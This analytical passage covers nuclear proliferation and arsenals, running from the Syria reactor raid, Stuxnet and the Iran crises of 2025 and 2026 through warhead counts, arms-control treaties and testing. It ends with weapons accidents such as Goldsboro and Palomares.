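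The raid on Syria had a clearer result. On 6 September 2007 Israel destroyed a nearly finished reactor that North Korea had helped to build in Syria's eastern desert. Syria belonged to the NPT but had not declared the reactor to the IAEA. Vipin Narang's *Seeking the Bomb* treats the project as an unusually brazen attempt at a secret weapons programme. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, cleared away the ruins, and is not known to have tried again. It had depended on a single reactor that it could not have built alone. Syria was also in a civil war from 2011, so we don't know whether it would have tried again in peacetime.

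Amos Yadlin, who flew in the 1981 raid and later headed Israeli military intelligence, has claimed that neither Iraq nor Syria ever fully resumed its programme. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* objects that this leaves out what Iraq did in the 1980s. The objection is correct, so only the Syrian case supports Yadlin's claim.

### Stuxnet, and how much time attacks buy

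Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, in 2009 and 2010. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have created it, though neither has admitted this. The plant's control system had no internet connection, so the worm travelled on USB sticks and similar devices. It infected many computers but did harm only when it found the particular arrangement of motors and controllers that Natanz used. Then it drove the centrifuges too fast and later slowed them almost to a stop, while it replayed normal readings to the operators.

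Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around that time, probably because of the Stuxnet worm. It soon replaced them, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. The worm delayed Iran by some months at most, although it did so without killing anyone or starting a war.

Attacks with bombs or commandos have a longer history. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in countries without the bomb. Kreps and Fuhrmann, in *Attacking the Atom*, found that some such attacks delayed proliferation, mainly by destroying facilities that the target needed and could not easily replace. They also found that the conditions behind these successes were not necessarily present in newer cases. Iran, for example, had several enrichment sites, one of them deep inside a mountain, and made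 its own centrifuges.

Attackers also don't choose their targets at random. Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, which covers 1941 to 2000, found that countries were more likely to attack a nuclear program if they thought its owner might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Neither the risk of retaliation nor international condemnation seems to have deterred them. The targets therefore had bitter enemies and strong reasons to want a bomb before anyone attacked them, which makes it easy to blame a raid for ambitions that already existed. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence from inside Iraq is valuable because it doesn't rely on comparing attacked countries with others.

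### The 2015 deal and the American exit

Western governments and the IAEA believe Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol the same month, and several rounds of UN sanctions followed.

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It promised to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, to keep no more than 300 kg of this enriched uranium, and to give inspectors much more access. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

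President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Iran kept to them for about another year, then began to exceed them in stages. A reviewer of Miller's work in a roundtable from the scholarly forum ISSF took the withdrawal as a sign of how tempting it is for presidents to abandon commitments made by a president of the other party. A country that expects this has less reason to accept limits, because sanctions may return even if it complies.

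Sabotage then made matters worse. In November 2020 assassins used a remote-controlled machine gun to kill Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist thought to have led the old weapons programme. Iran's parliament responded with a law that required the government to expand enrichment and restrict inspections. In February 2021 Iran again stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges. In April an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and within days Iran began enriching to 60 percent. Iran blamed Israel for both attacks. The parliament already wanted a harder line and Iran was also looking for bargaining power, so the attacks may have been partly an occasion for steps Iran already had reasons to take.

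In November 2021 Iran had 17.7 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to an IAEA document reported by Radio Farda. By June 2025 it had 25 times as much. Levite and Dalton quote Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, who in 2024 compared a bomb to a car and said that Iran had made the engine and the gearbox.

### From the strikes of June 2025 to the war of 2026

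On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had not explained uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The campaign lasted 12 days, and the United States joined it on 22 June. By the end, the three enrichment plants known to be operating were in ruins or badly damaged. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

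In Cairo in September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed on inspection procedures, and inspectors returned to several undamaged sites. But European governments restored the UN sanctions later that month, using a "snapback" clause in the 2015 deal. According to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, they did so because Iran had not entered direct talks with the United States, resumed full cooperation or clarified what had happened to its uranium. Iran stopped carrying out the Cairo agreement and formally ended it on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution against Iran.

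The United States and Iran held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. One of their strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him, according to Sharifi in *Security Failures Prompt Iran To Consider Widening Pool For Top Intelligence Job*. Ali Khamenei had for years declared that Islam forbids nuclear weapons. Outsiders never agreed on how much this ruling restrained Iran's nuclear programme, and Mojtaba may not feel bound by it.

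The second attempt came on 17 June, when Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum. Tabnak's *Text of Rafael Grossi's Report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council* (2026), published in Persian by an Iranian news site, describes its nuclear terms. A final agreement would settle what happens to the enriched uranium, and one method would be to dilute it inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. On 19 July an Iranian deputy foreign minister said that the United States had stopped carrying out all its commitments and that Iran was responding in kind.

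On 9 September, the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* gives the vote as 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia and China, which can each veto new Council measures, voted against. In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility". UN sanctions on Iran were already back in force, so the Council had few further penalties to threaten.

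### The missing uranium

In its most recent report on Iran, dated 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. The agency did not find that Iran had diverted any material. In the preceding months, inspectors could visit only the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel. The uranium figures below come from the agency's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026).

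| | Before the June 2025 strikes | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium at 60 percent | 440.9 kg, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg | Location and condition unverified |
| Uranium at lower levels, up to 20 percent | About 8,600 kg in gas form | Location and condition unverified |
| Plants at Natanz and Fordow | Operating under inspection | In ruins or badly damaged; no inspections |
| New plant at Isfahan | Declared on 12 June 2025, but not yet inspected | Exact location unknown; may or may not contain uranium |
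| Centrifuges | No access to the workshops since February 2021 | Number unknown |

Most of the 60 percent enriched uranium probably survived. ThePrint reported early in 2026 that the IAEA and Western governments believed this. The IAEA thinks more than 200 kg is at a single site, and its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in March that a significant amount was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Diplomats suspect that the new enrichment plant is in the same tunnels, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In February, satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance. Iran could have been moving the uranium, or only repairing or sealing the tunnels.

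In late November the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, reported unusually fast construction inside a mountain at Behjatabad, between Isfahan and Natanz. Asharq Al-Awsat's *American Institute Spots Fortified Underground Iranian Facility Under Rapid Construction* (2026) dates the first earthworks to December 2025, six months after the first strikes. The institute said the site's purpose was unclear and that it might be for missiles, but it could not rule out a nuclear purpose.

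Iran says it will not readmit inspectors to the bombed sites while the United States threatens to attack the sites again. Mohammad Eslami, the head of its atomic energy organisation, added on 29 November that the IAEA cannot demand inspections while it refuses to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that no technical obstacle prevents inspections and that Iran cannot suspend its obligations on its own. Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat, sympathises with Iran's frustration but thinks the country should stay in the NPT.

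The IAEA maintains that a state cannot suspend a safeguards agreement under any circumstances, and its legal position is strong. Iran also has a real security worry, because telling inspectors where its uranium is could show the United States and Israel where to bomb. But a government secretly preparing a weapon would give the same reason for keeping inspectors out.

### Has force worked in Iran?

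Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, defended the war in November by saying that "victory is they can never have a nuclear weapon", according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*. The policy has not failed by that standard, because there is no evidence that Iran has a bomb. But the absence of a bomb since the strikes is weak evidence that they prevented one. Iran had no bomb in June 2025 either, after four years of enriching uranium to 60 percent, and American intelligence agencies had judged three months earlier that it was not building one.

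A better argument for the strikes is that they stopped Iran's known plants from adding to the stockpile. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, written just before the strikes, favoured a negotiated settlement but reported that Iran was speeding up its production of near-weapons-grade uranium. Another year and a half at that pace would have given Iran material for many more bombs. Israel has also killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists, and its intelligence services have shown that they can find people and places Iran wants to hide, so an Iranian leader who ordered a bomb today would have to expect Israel to learn of it.

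The strikes did less to remove the shortest route to a first bomb. Nearly all the work of enriching Iran's 60 percent uranium to weapons grade is already done. Finishing enough for one bomb would take fewer than 140 separative work units, which about 170 of Iran's advanced centrifuges could do in roughly two months. Iran had many times that number at Natanz and Fordow, and nobody outside the country knows how many are left. Iran would still have to turn the material into a working weapon. The United States and Israel evidently didn't think the first campaign had settled the matter, since they went back to war eight months later.

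The strikes also deprived outsiders of most of their knowledge of the programme. Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian sites almost every day and could still measure the uranium that mattered most. They can no longer measure it. The strikes don't explain the whole loss, because inspectors' access was already much worse than under the 2015 deal and Iran had been obstructing the inquiry into the uranium traces for years.

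Iranian politicians have become much more open about wanting a nuclear weapon, or at least about leaving the NPT. In September, members of parliament submitted a withdrawal bill, according to *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) from Press TV, part of Iran's state broadcaster. That month, one member called for nuclear tests as soon as possible, and 32 former officials demanded immediate withdrawal. In mid-November, another senior member called leaving the treaty a "serious national demand", Press TV reported in *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026). Such statements are partly meant for foreign audiences, and Iranian politicians have threatened to leave the treaty before, but few used to call openly for a bomb. The decision rests with the supreme leader and the security council around him, not parliament.

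Mousavian argues that leaving the treaty to build a bomb would make Iran less safe, because it could provoke another attack before the bomb was ready. Monteiro and Debs make the same point about any state with a much stronger enemy. This is a good reason not to try openly, but it applies less well to a small secret effort that uses uranium Iran already has. Without inspectors, other governments would have to rely on spies to tell whether Iran had begun one.

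### What other governments may conclude

The simple lesson many people draw from the past two decades is that countries that give up nuclear weapons get invaded and countries that keep them don't. Libya abandoned its programme in 2003. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, and the rebels killed him. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil, and Russia later invaded. North Korea left the NPT and built a bomb, and nobody has attacked it.

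Some governments have drawn this lesson. North Korea's foreign ministry said in 2011 that the West had used the Libyan deal to disarm the country before invading it. Khamenei made a similar argument that year, mocking Gaddafi for handing over his nuclear equipment. Both governments were defending policies they already had, so Libya may not have changed their minds, but it gave them a strong argument to use at home.

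The three cases support the lesson less well than they seem to. Neither Libya nor Ukraine gave up a working deterrent, since Libya's centrifuges were mostly still in crates and Ukraine never controlled its warheads. North Korea was not invaded in the more than fifty years between the Korean War and its first nuclear test, largely because it could shell Seoul and had China's support. The bomb has probably made it safer still, but North Korea was unusually able to survive the years it took to build one.

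Iraq, Syria and Iran were in a weaker position, and all three came under attack before they had a weapon. A government deciding whether to seek one has to consider these cases too. So far the lesson has affected political rhetoric more than government policy. No country is known to have started a new weapons programme since Gaddafi fell, although a secret one may have gone undetected.

The Iranian case may matter more to other governments than Libya's, because Iran followed neither example. It kept to a deal until the United States abandoned it, then built up enough material for ten bombs but did not make one. Its experience is a good argument against staying at the threshold. A government that agrees could either build the bomb quickly and in secret or stay well away from the threshold. Its choice will depend largely on whether it trusts the countries offering it a deal.

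## The size of existing arsenals: growth, reduction and new growth

Inspections, sanctions and air raids are meant to keep more governments from getting the bomb, and they did not limit the arsenals of the United States and the Soviet Union, which grew for decades. The world had about 300 nuclear warheads in 1950, about 20,000 in 1960 and about 40,000 in 1967, when the American stockpile peaked at 31,255. The Soviet Union kept building, and the world total reached about 70,000 in 1986. By January 2026 it had fallen about 83 percent, to 12,187. The decline was fastest in the 1990s and has now almost stopped.

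### Why the superpowers built so many

Destroying cities takes far fewer weapons than this. In the late 1960s the Pentagon calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads reaching their targets would kill about 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy about three-quarters of Soviet industry. Another 400 would raise the deaths to 39 percent but do almost no further damage to industry, because the first 400 would already have hit most of it.

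American planners wanted thousands more warheads because they also aimed at Soviet weapons. A missile in a concrete silo can survive anything but a very close hit, and attacking missiles sometimes fail, so planners often assigned two warheads to one silo. Every new Soviet silo or bomber base raised the number of warheads the United States thought it needed.

Fear of a surprise attack pushed the numbers up further. If a government wants 400 warheads left after an enemy strikes first, and expects only one in ten to survive, it has to build 4,000. Its rival then has more targets to hit and more reason to fear a first strike, so the rival builds more too, which lowers the share of the first government's warheads that would survive.

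In 1970 the United States began to deploy missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to send warheads to several different targets. If an attacker assigns two warheads to each silo, one missile with ten warheads can destroy five enemy missiles, and fifty warheads if each of those missiles also carries ten. This gave both sides a stronger reason to strike first, or at least to fear that the other would.

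Some of the growth had little to do with the enemy. Laderman and colleagues recount that the branches of the American armed forces competed for money and weapons, and that each had its own target maps and attack plans until the government drew up a single nuclear war plan in 1960. In 1959 and 1960 American factories built more than 7,000 warheads a year. They also made more fissile material than anyone needed, and a review in the 1990s found a surplus of 174 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 38 tonnes of plutonium. By the IAEA's yardstick of 8 kg per bomb, the plutonium alone was enough for 4,750 bombs.

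### How analysts count warheads

Most governments don't publish the size of their arsenals, so the figures are estimates. Kristensen and Korda use official reports and satellite images to count missiles, aircraft and submarines, then estimate how many warheads each carries. They also check how many weapons a country could make from its fissile material. They assume that only a third of China's 300 DF-26 missile launchers have a nuclear role. If that one assumption is wrong, their total for China could be off by a hundred warheads or more.

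Estimates of nuclear arsenals distinguish between deployed, stored and retired warheads. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Stored warheads would need some preparation before use. Deployed and stored warheads together make up the military stockpile. The total inventory also includes retired warheads, which have left military service but are still intact.

| State, January 2026 | Deployed | Stored | Military stockpile | Change in stockpile since January 2025 | Retired | Total inventory |
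|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | +91 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 0 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | +20 | – | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 290 | 0 | 80 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | 225 | 0 | – | 225 |
| India | 12 | 178 | 190 | +10 | – | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 | 0 | – | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 | 0 | – | 90 |
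| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 | +10 | – | 60 |
| **World** | **4,012** | **5,733** | **9,745** | **+131** | **2,442** | **12,187** |

The total inventory fell by 54 during 2025, although the number of usable warheads rose:

Change in total = change in stockpile + change in retired warheads = 131 − 185 = −54

Part of this change comes from revised counting. Most of Russia's 91 extra warheads come from a new estimate of its short-range weapons, not from new production. The retired column also includes 80 old French warheads that the previous year's table did not list. Without these two revisions, the stockpile grew by about 40, while Russia and the United States got rid of 265 retired warheads, for a net fall of 225. The figure of 40 slightly understates the growth, because Russia also deployed some new launchers. But the adjusted figures suggest that governments dismantled more and built less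 in 2025 than the published totals imply.

The total can't keep falling this way for long, because at 265 a year the two countries would run out of retired warheads to dismantle in about nine years. Kristensen and Korda expect it to start rising well before then, because dismantlement is slowing while production elsewhere is speeding up.

### Where arsenals are growing

China's arsenal is growing faster than any other and has nearly doubled since 2020. Much of the concern is about three fields of missile silos in northern China. The US Defense Department reported in December 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into them. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, puts the number in the hundreds. Kristensen and Korda, whose estimates SIPRI publishes, list 320 silo-based launchers but assign only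 150 warheads to them. Even empty silos help protect the others, because an attacker can't easily tell which are armed and would have to aim at all of them.

China's arsenal could pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would still be only about a quarter of the current American or Russian stockpile. China has enough fissile material for roughly 1,000 warheads. Analysts think it stopped producing this material for weapons by about 1990, so it would have to resume production to build many more.

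The Chinese government hasn't explained the expansion. In its 2025 white paper on arms control, it doesn't acknowledge the build-up, according to Laderman and colleagues, but complains about American missile defences and withdrawals from treaties. The US Defense Department thinks China wants to deter or constrain American military action. That view is compatible with China's complaints, because a small arsenal that must survive a first strike and then get past missile defences has to grow as American forces improve, even if China keeps its promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

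Kim Jong Un has promised to expand North Korea's arsenal "exponentially". Kristensen and Korda think the country has assembled about 60 warheads and has material for at least 90, while Laderman and colleagues use a figure of about 75. North Korea has to divide its scarce fissile material among short-range battlefield weapons, long-range missiles aimed at the United States and new weapons for submarines. There is no public evidence that it has a working warhead for its intercontinental missiles.

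Britain and France, two of the older nuclear powers, have reversed earlier policies. Britain said in 2010 that it would cut its stockpile to no more than 180 warheads, but in 2021 it raised the ceiling to 260 and stopped publishing the actual number. It may not need to build many new warheads, because it still stores some that it retired but did not dismantle. In March 2026 President Macron announced that France would increase its arsenal and stop disclosing its size. France is also preparing an airbase for two more squadrons of nuclear-capable aircraft by 2035, which would roughly double the number it has now.

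India and China may be changing how they keep their weapons in peacetime. Both have traditionally stored warheads apart from missiles, which makes an accidental or unauthorised launch very unlikely. Kristensen and Korda now estimate that India occasionally sends about 12 warheads to sea on a submarine and that China has about 34 deployed. The evidence is thin, and for China it rests partly on private remarks by American officials. The numbers are small, but a submarine can't collect warheads from a storage site once it is at sea, so a country that wants to be able to retaliate from submarines has to stop storing some of its warheads apart from its missiles.

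### What the treaties limited

American and Soviet negotiators could limit only what each side could check. Satellites could spot missile silos and submarines, but not warheads, which are small enough to hide indoors. The two countries' first agreement on offensive weapons, in 1972, therefore froze the number of missile launchers and relied on satellites for verification. It didn't limit warheads, and both countries added thousands over the next decade by putting several on each missile.

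The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range forces went much further, banning all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them while inspectors from the other side watched. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. START, signed in 1991, cut long-range forces to 6,000 warheads on each side under the treaty's counting rules.

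New START, signed in 2010, limited each country to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed strategic warheads to arm them. The two governments exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when they moved or replaced a missile. Each could also make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile, and the crew opened its nose so the inspectors could count the warheads, which stayed covered.

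New START counted each bomber as a single warhead, however many it could carry. This explains why the last American declaration, in May 2023, gave 1,419 deployed warheads while the table above gives 1,770. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the United States has about 1,370 warheads on missiles and about 50 deployed bombers, a total of 1,420 under the treaty's counting rule. They also count about 300 weapons stored at bomber bases and at least 100 short-range bombs in Europe, which the treaty did not cover. The treaty did not limit stored warheads either, and no treaty has required the United States or Russia to dismantle a nuclear warhead.

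Verification under New START had broken down years before the treaty expired in February 2026. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and stopped sharing data, though it said it would stay within the treaty's limits. The expiry removed the legal limit on deployed warheads and any obligation to resume inspections or data sharing.

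Without the ceiling, both countries can expand their deployed forces without building new warheads. The United States has about 3,500 strategic warheads but deploys only about 1,670 of them. Each of its 400 land-based missiles carries one, although half could carry up to three. Russia deploys about 1,800 of its 2,600 strategic warheads. Loading the rest would take time and money, but the United States could in principle double its deployed strategic force, while Russia could increase its own by less than half. This may be one reason Russia has been keener to keep the ceiling.

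### Talks without a treaty

Russia offered to keep New START's warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same. It says it got no answer, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of an informal understanding that neither country would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a new deal. Any such understanding would have expired in August.

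The United States wants any new treaty to include China, but China says that the United States and Russia must first make substantial cuts. Russia wants the British and French arsenals taken into account too. These positions are hard to reconcile because the arsenals differ so much in size. An equal ceiling for the three largest powers would either allow China to multiply its arsenal or require the other two to give up most of theirs. Unequal ceilings would commit China to permanently having a smaller arsenal than the other two.

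Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first three-way summit of these countries. Their statement, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes that the statement sets no deadline or negotiating format and doesn't commit anyone to a treaty. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that Xi also proposed a channel for communicating in a crisis. That may be the easiest part to agree on, since it doesn't require anyone to reveal or give up a weapon. Trump acknowledged that the rest would be difficult, saying that "once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them."

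### Nuclear testing

A country can build more copies of a proven warhead without testing, but testing matters a great deal for new designs, especially warheads small and light enough for one missile to carry several. Governments have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests, about half of them American. The last Soviet test was in 1990 and the last American one in 1992. Since 1998 only North Korea is known to have tested a weapon, most recently in 2017.

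The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it has never taken effect because several of the countries that must ratify it have not. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares* reports that Russian diplomat Mikhail Ulyanov recently warned that Russia would respond if another country tested.

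In October 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, is responsible for testing warheads, and that later statements by senior officials left unclear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile flights. A year later the government still had not said clearly whether it would resume explosive tests, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*.

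The United States would probably lose more than it gained by resuming nuclear tests. It has data from 1,054 tests, compared with China's 45. The specialists interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected other countries to test if the United States did, and to use the opportunity to catch up.

Supporters of testing can answer that China may already be testing in secret, as American officials allege. One way to hide a small nuclear explosion is to set it off in a large underground cavity, so that the surrounding rock shakes less and distant seismometers record a weaker signal. In September 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for warheads, imitated this in Nevada with conventional explosives. NNSA (2026) says the experiment will help it detect low-yield nuclear tests. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing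 Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, links it to the allegations against China. The experiment shows that the United States takes this method seriously, but it is not evidence that China has used it.

### Was the growth ever contained?

Treaties deserve part of the credit for the cut of more than four-fifths in nuclear arsenals. The 1987 INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles. Under New START, American and Russian missiles carried fewer warheads than they could have, even though both countries had spare warheads in storage. The two hostile governments also sent inspectors to count each other's weapons for most of three decades.

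But treaties explain less of the fall in the total number of weapons. The American stockpile began to shrink after 1967, twenty years before any treaty required a reduction, as the armed forces retired older weapons. In 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections. By then the Cold War was ending and neither government had much use for these weapons. Arms control probably made the cuts deeper and harder to reverse, but cuts on this scale would have been unlikely if the rivalry had continued.

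The opposite view is that vertical proliferation was never contained. The arsenals grew for forty years, all nine nuclear-armed states are now improving theirs, and seven of them have never accepted a treaty limit on how many warheads they have. Much of the reduction is also reversible. The United States still stores nearly 20,000 plutonium cores, most of them from dismantled warheads, at a plant in Texas. Worldwide, about 1,100 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 140 tonnes of plutonium are in weapons or available for them, according to SIPRI (2026).

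From the early 1990s until 2026, the United States and Russia, which hold the great majority of the world's warheads, accepted limits on their long-range nuclear forces. For most of that time, each could check that the other was complying. But the limits lasted only as long as both governments wanted them. When Russia stopped cooperating in 2023, the United States could protest and withhold its own data, but it couldn't force Russia to readmit inspectors. A country without nuclear weapons that refused inspections would risk sanctions or even air strikes, whereas Russia has thousands of warheads to deter an attack and a veto in the Security Council.

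## Weapons accidents and false alarms

A country that keeps nuclear weapons ready for use must prevent them from exploding by accident and prevent its leaders from firing them at an enemy who hasn't attacked. No government has yet made either mistake, but declassified papers show that some American officials thought the margin was very small.

### Always and never

In *The final switch*, Wellerstein (2013) credits the journalist Eric Schlosser with an elegant statement of the weapon designer's problem, which is that a nuclear weapon must always explode when its owner orders it to and never at any other time. These aims conflict because any switch that could prevent an accident could also stick in a war.

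Crews kept early American bombs safe by storing the fissile core apart from the explosives and inserting it only when they might need the bomb. In the late 1950s, "sealed-pit" weapons, with the core built in, replaced these bombs because the Air Force wanted some of its bombers armed and ready at all times. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion a "negligible factor". Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, was less confident. In a 1959 study included in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), the laboratory described safety in a force kept ready to fight as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages" and warned that people might mistake an accident for the start of a war.

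Designers have since relied on several protections, including one-point safety. A fission bomb squeezes its core with explosives that must go off in precise coordination. In a one-point-safe weapon, an explosion that starts at a single place, as it might in a fire, squeezes the core too unevenly to cause a significant nuclear explosion. The American standard allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that such an explosion will produce a nuclear yield above that of four pounds of TNT. The explosives can still blow the weapon apart and scatter its plutonium.

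Environmental sensing switches keep the firing circuit open until they detect the conditions of a real delivery, such as the acceleration of a missile launch or a long fall through the air. Newer weapons also isolate the circuit behind barriers that let through only a signal too distinctive for stray current to reproduce. Some parts needed for detonation are designed to fail early in a fire, before the barriers do.

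Permissive action links are coded locks that keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code held by a higher authority. They protect against unauthorized use more than accidents, since a soldier or thief who gets hold of the weapon can't simply use it. They also prevent a loyal crew from using the weapon if the code doesn't reach them.

In 1968 the US government required that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion not exceed one in a billion per weapon over its lifetime under normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident. For an arsenal of 10,000 weapons, the first limit allows a total chance of about one in 100,000 over the weapons' lifetime.

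These are targets, and nobody can stage enough accidents to test whether the weapons meet them. In the mid-1970s, a review of the American stockpile found that engineers couldn't calculate how unsafe the older weapons were in some kinds of accident. Senior officials decided that, since no weapon had exploded by accident, they could commission more studies and wait for better designs. Sandia's experts found this disturbing and named four weapons that needed urgent attention. The Defense Department accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979, but Sandia was still worried about all four in the mid-1980s.

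### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, after a fuel leak. It was on airborne alert, which kept some armed bombers flying so that a surprise attack couldn't destroy them all on the ground. It carried two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each. One of them went through almost its whole firing sequence, according to a 1987 Sandia review.

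| Step | In a real attack | At Goldsboro |
|---|---|---|
| Arming pin | A crew member pulls it out with a cord from the cockpit | The twisting of the bomb bay pulled it out |
| Internal power | A generator starts as the bomb leaves the aircraft | The generator started |
| Pressure switches | They close as the bomb falls | They closed |
| Parachute and timer | They slow the bomb and delay the next steps | Both worked |
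| Batteries | They power the firing circuit | They switched on |
| Crush switch | It sends the firing signal when the bomb hits the ground | It sent the signal |
| Ready-safe switch | The crew sets it to "armed" from the cockpit | It was still on "safe", and the bomb did not explode |

The other bomb fell without a parachute and broke up in a muddy field. Its timer never started the high-voltage battery, so it was further from exploding. But the impact turned its arming switch to "armed" and damaged the contacts the switch needed to work. The National Security Archive named this bomb as the nearer miss when it first published Sandia's 1961 report on the crash, but corrected itself after hearing from Schlosser. Searchers never found one part containing highly enriched uranium, and the government bought the right to stop anyone from digging there.

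In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety specialist at Sandia, reviewed the 1961 accident in a memorandum titled "How I learned to mistrust the H-Bomb". According to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), Jones counted four safety mechanisms. One didn't work in the air, and the aircraft's break-up defeated two more, which left "one simple, dynamo-technology, low-voltage switch". He concluded that the bomb was not safe enough for airborne alert.

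In a film for its own staff, Sandia said that one could describe the bomb as having worked exactly as designed, or say that all but one of its switches had operated. It added that the same kind of switch had moved by accident in some thirty other incidents. McNamara told officials in 1963 that an explosion had been averted "by the slightest margin of chance". Some later readers found this exaggerated, because an implosion bomb is hard to set off by accident. Wellerstein answers that this difficulty is irrelevant because the bomb was going through its normal sequence and its explosives would have fired correctly.

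We can't calculate a probability from "one switch". Thirty failures show that the switch was unreliable, but we would also need to know how often it stayed in the correct position. Jones more usefully asked whether the crash could also have defeated the last safeguard. He thought it credible that a short circuit during the break-up could have armed the bomb.

Safeguards protect much less well when one event can defeat several of them. Suppose a bomb has four safeguards, and each fails in one crash out of a hundred. If the failures are independent, all four fail together in one crash out of 100 million. But if the aircraft's break-up defeats three of them at once, the chance that all four fail in that crash is one in a hundred.

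### Four later accidents

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with a refuelling tanker above the Spanish village of Palomares, killing seven airmen. The conventional explosives in two of the B-52's four hydrogen bombs went off when the bombs hit the ground. There was no nuclear explosion, but the blasts scattered plutonium over the area. The head of the Atomic Energy Commission had pointed out this danger in 1958. Another bomb lay on the seabed for almost three months. Air Force press officers told journalists that "the thing that is not a bomb" was still missing, because American policy was not to confirm the presence of nuclear weapons abroad.

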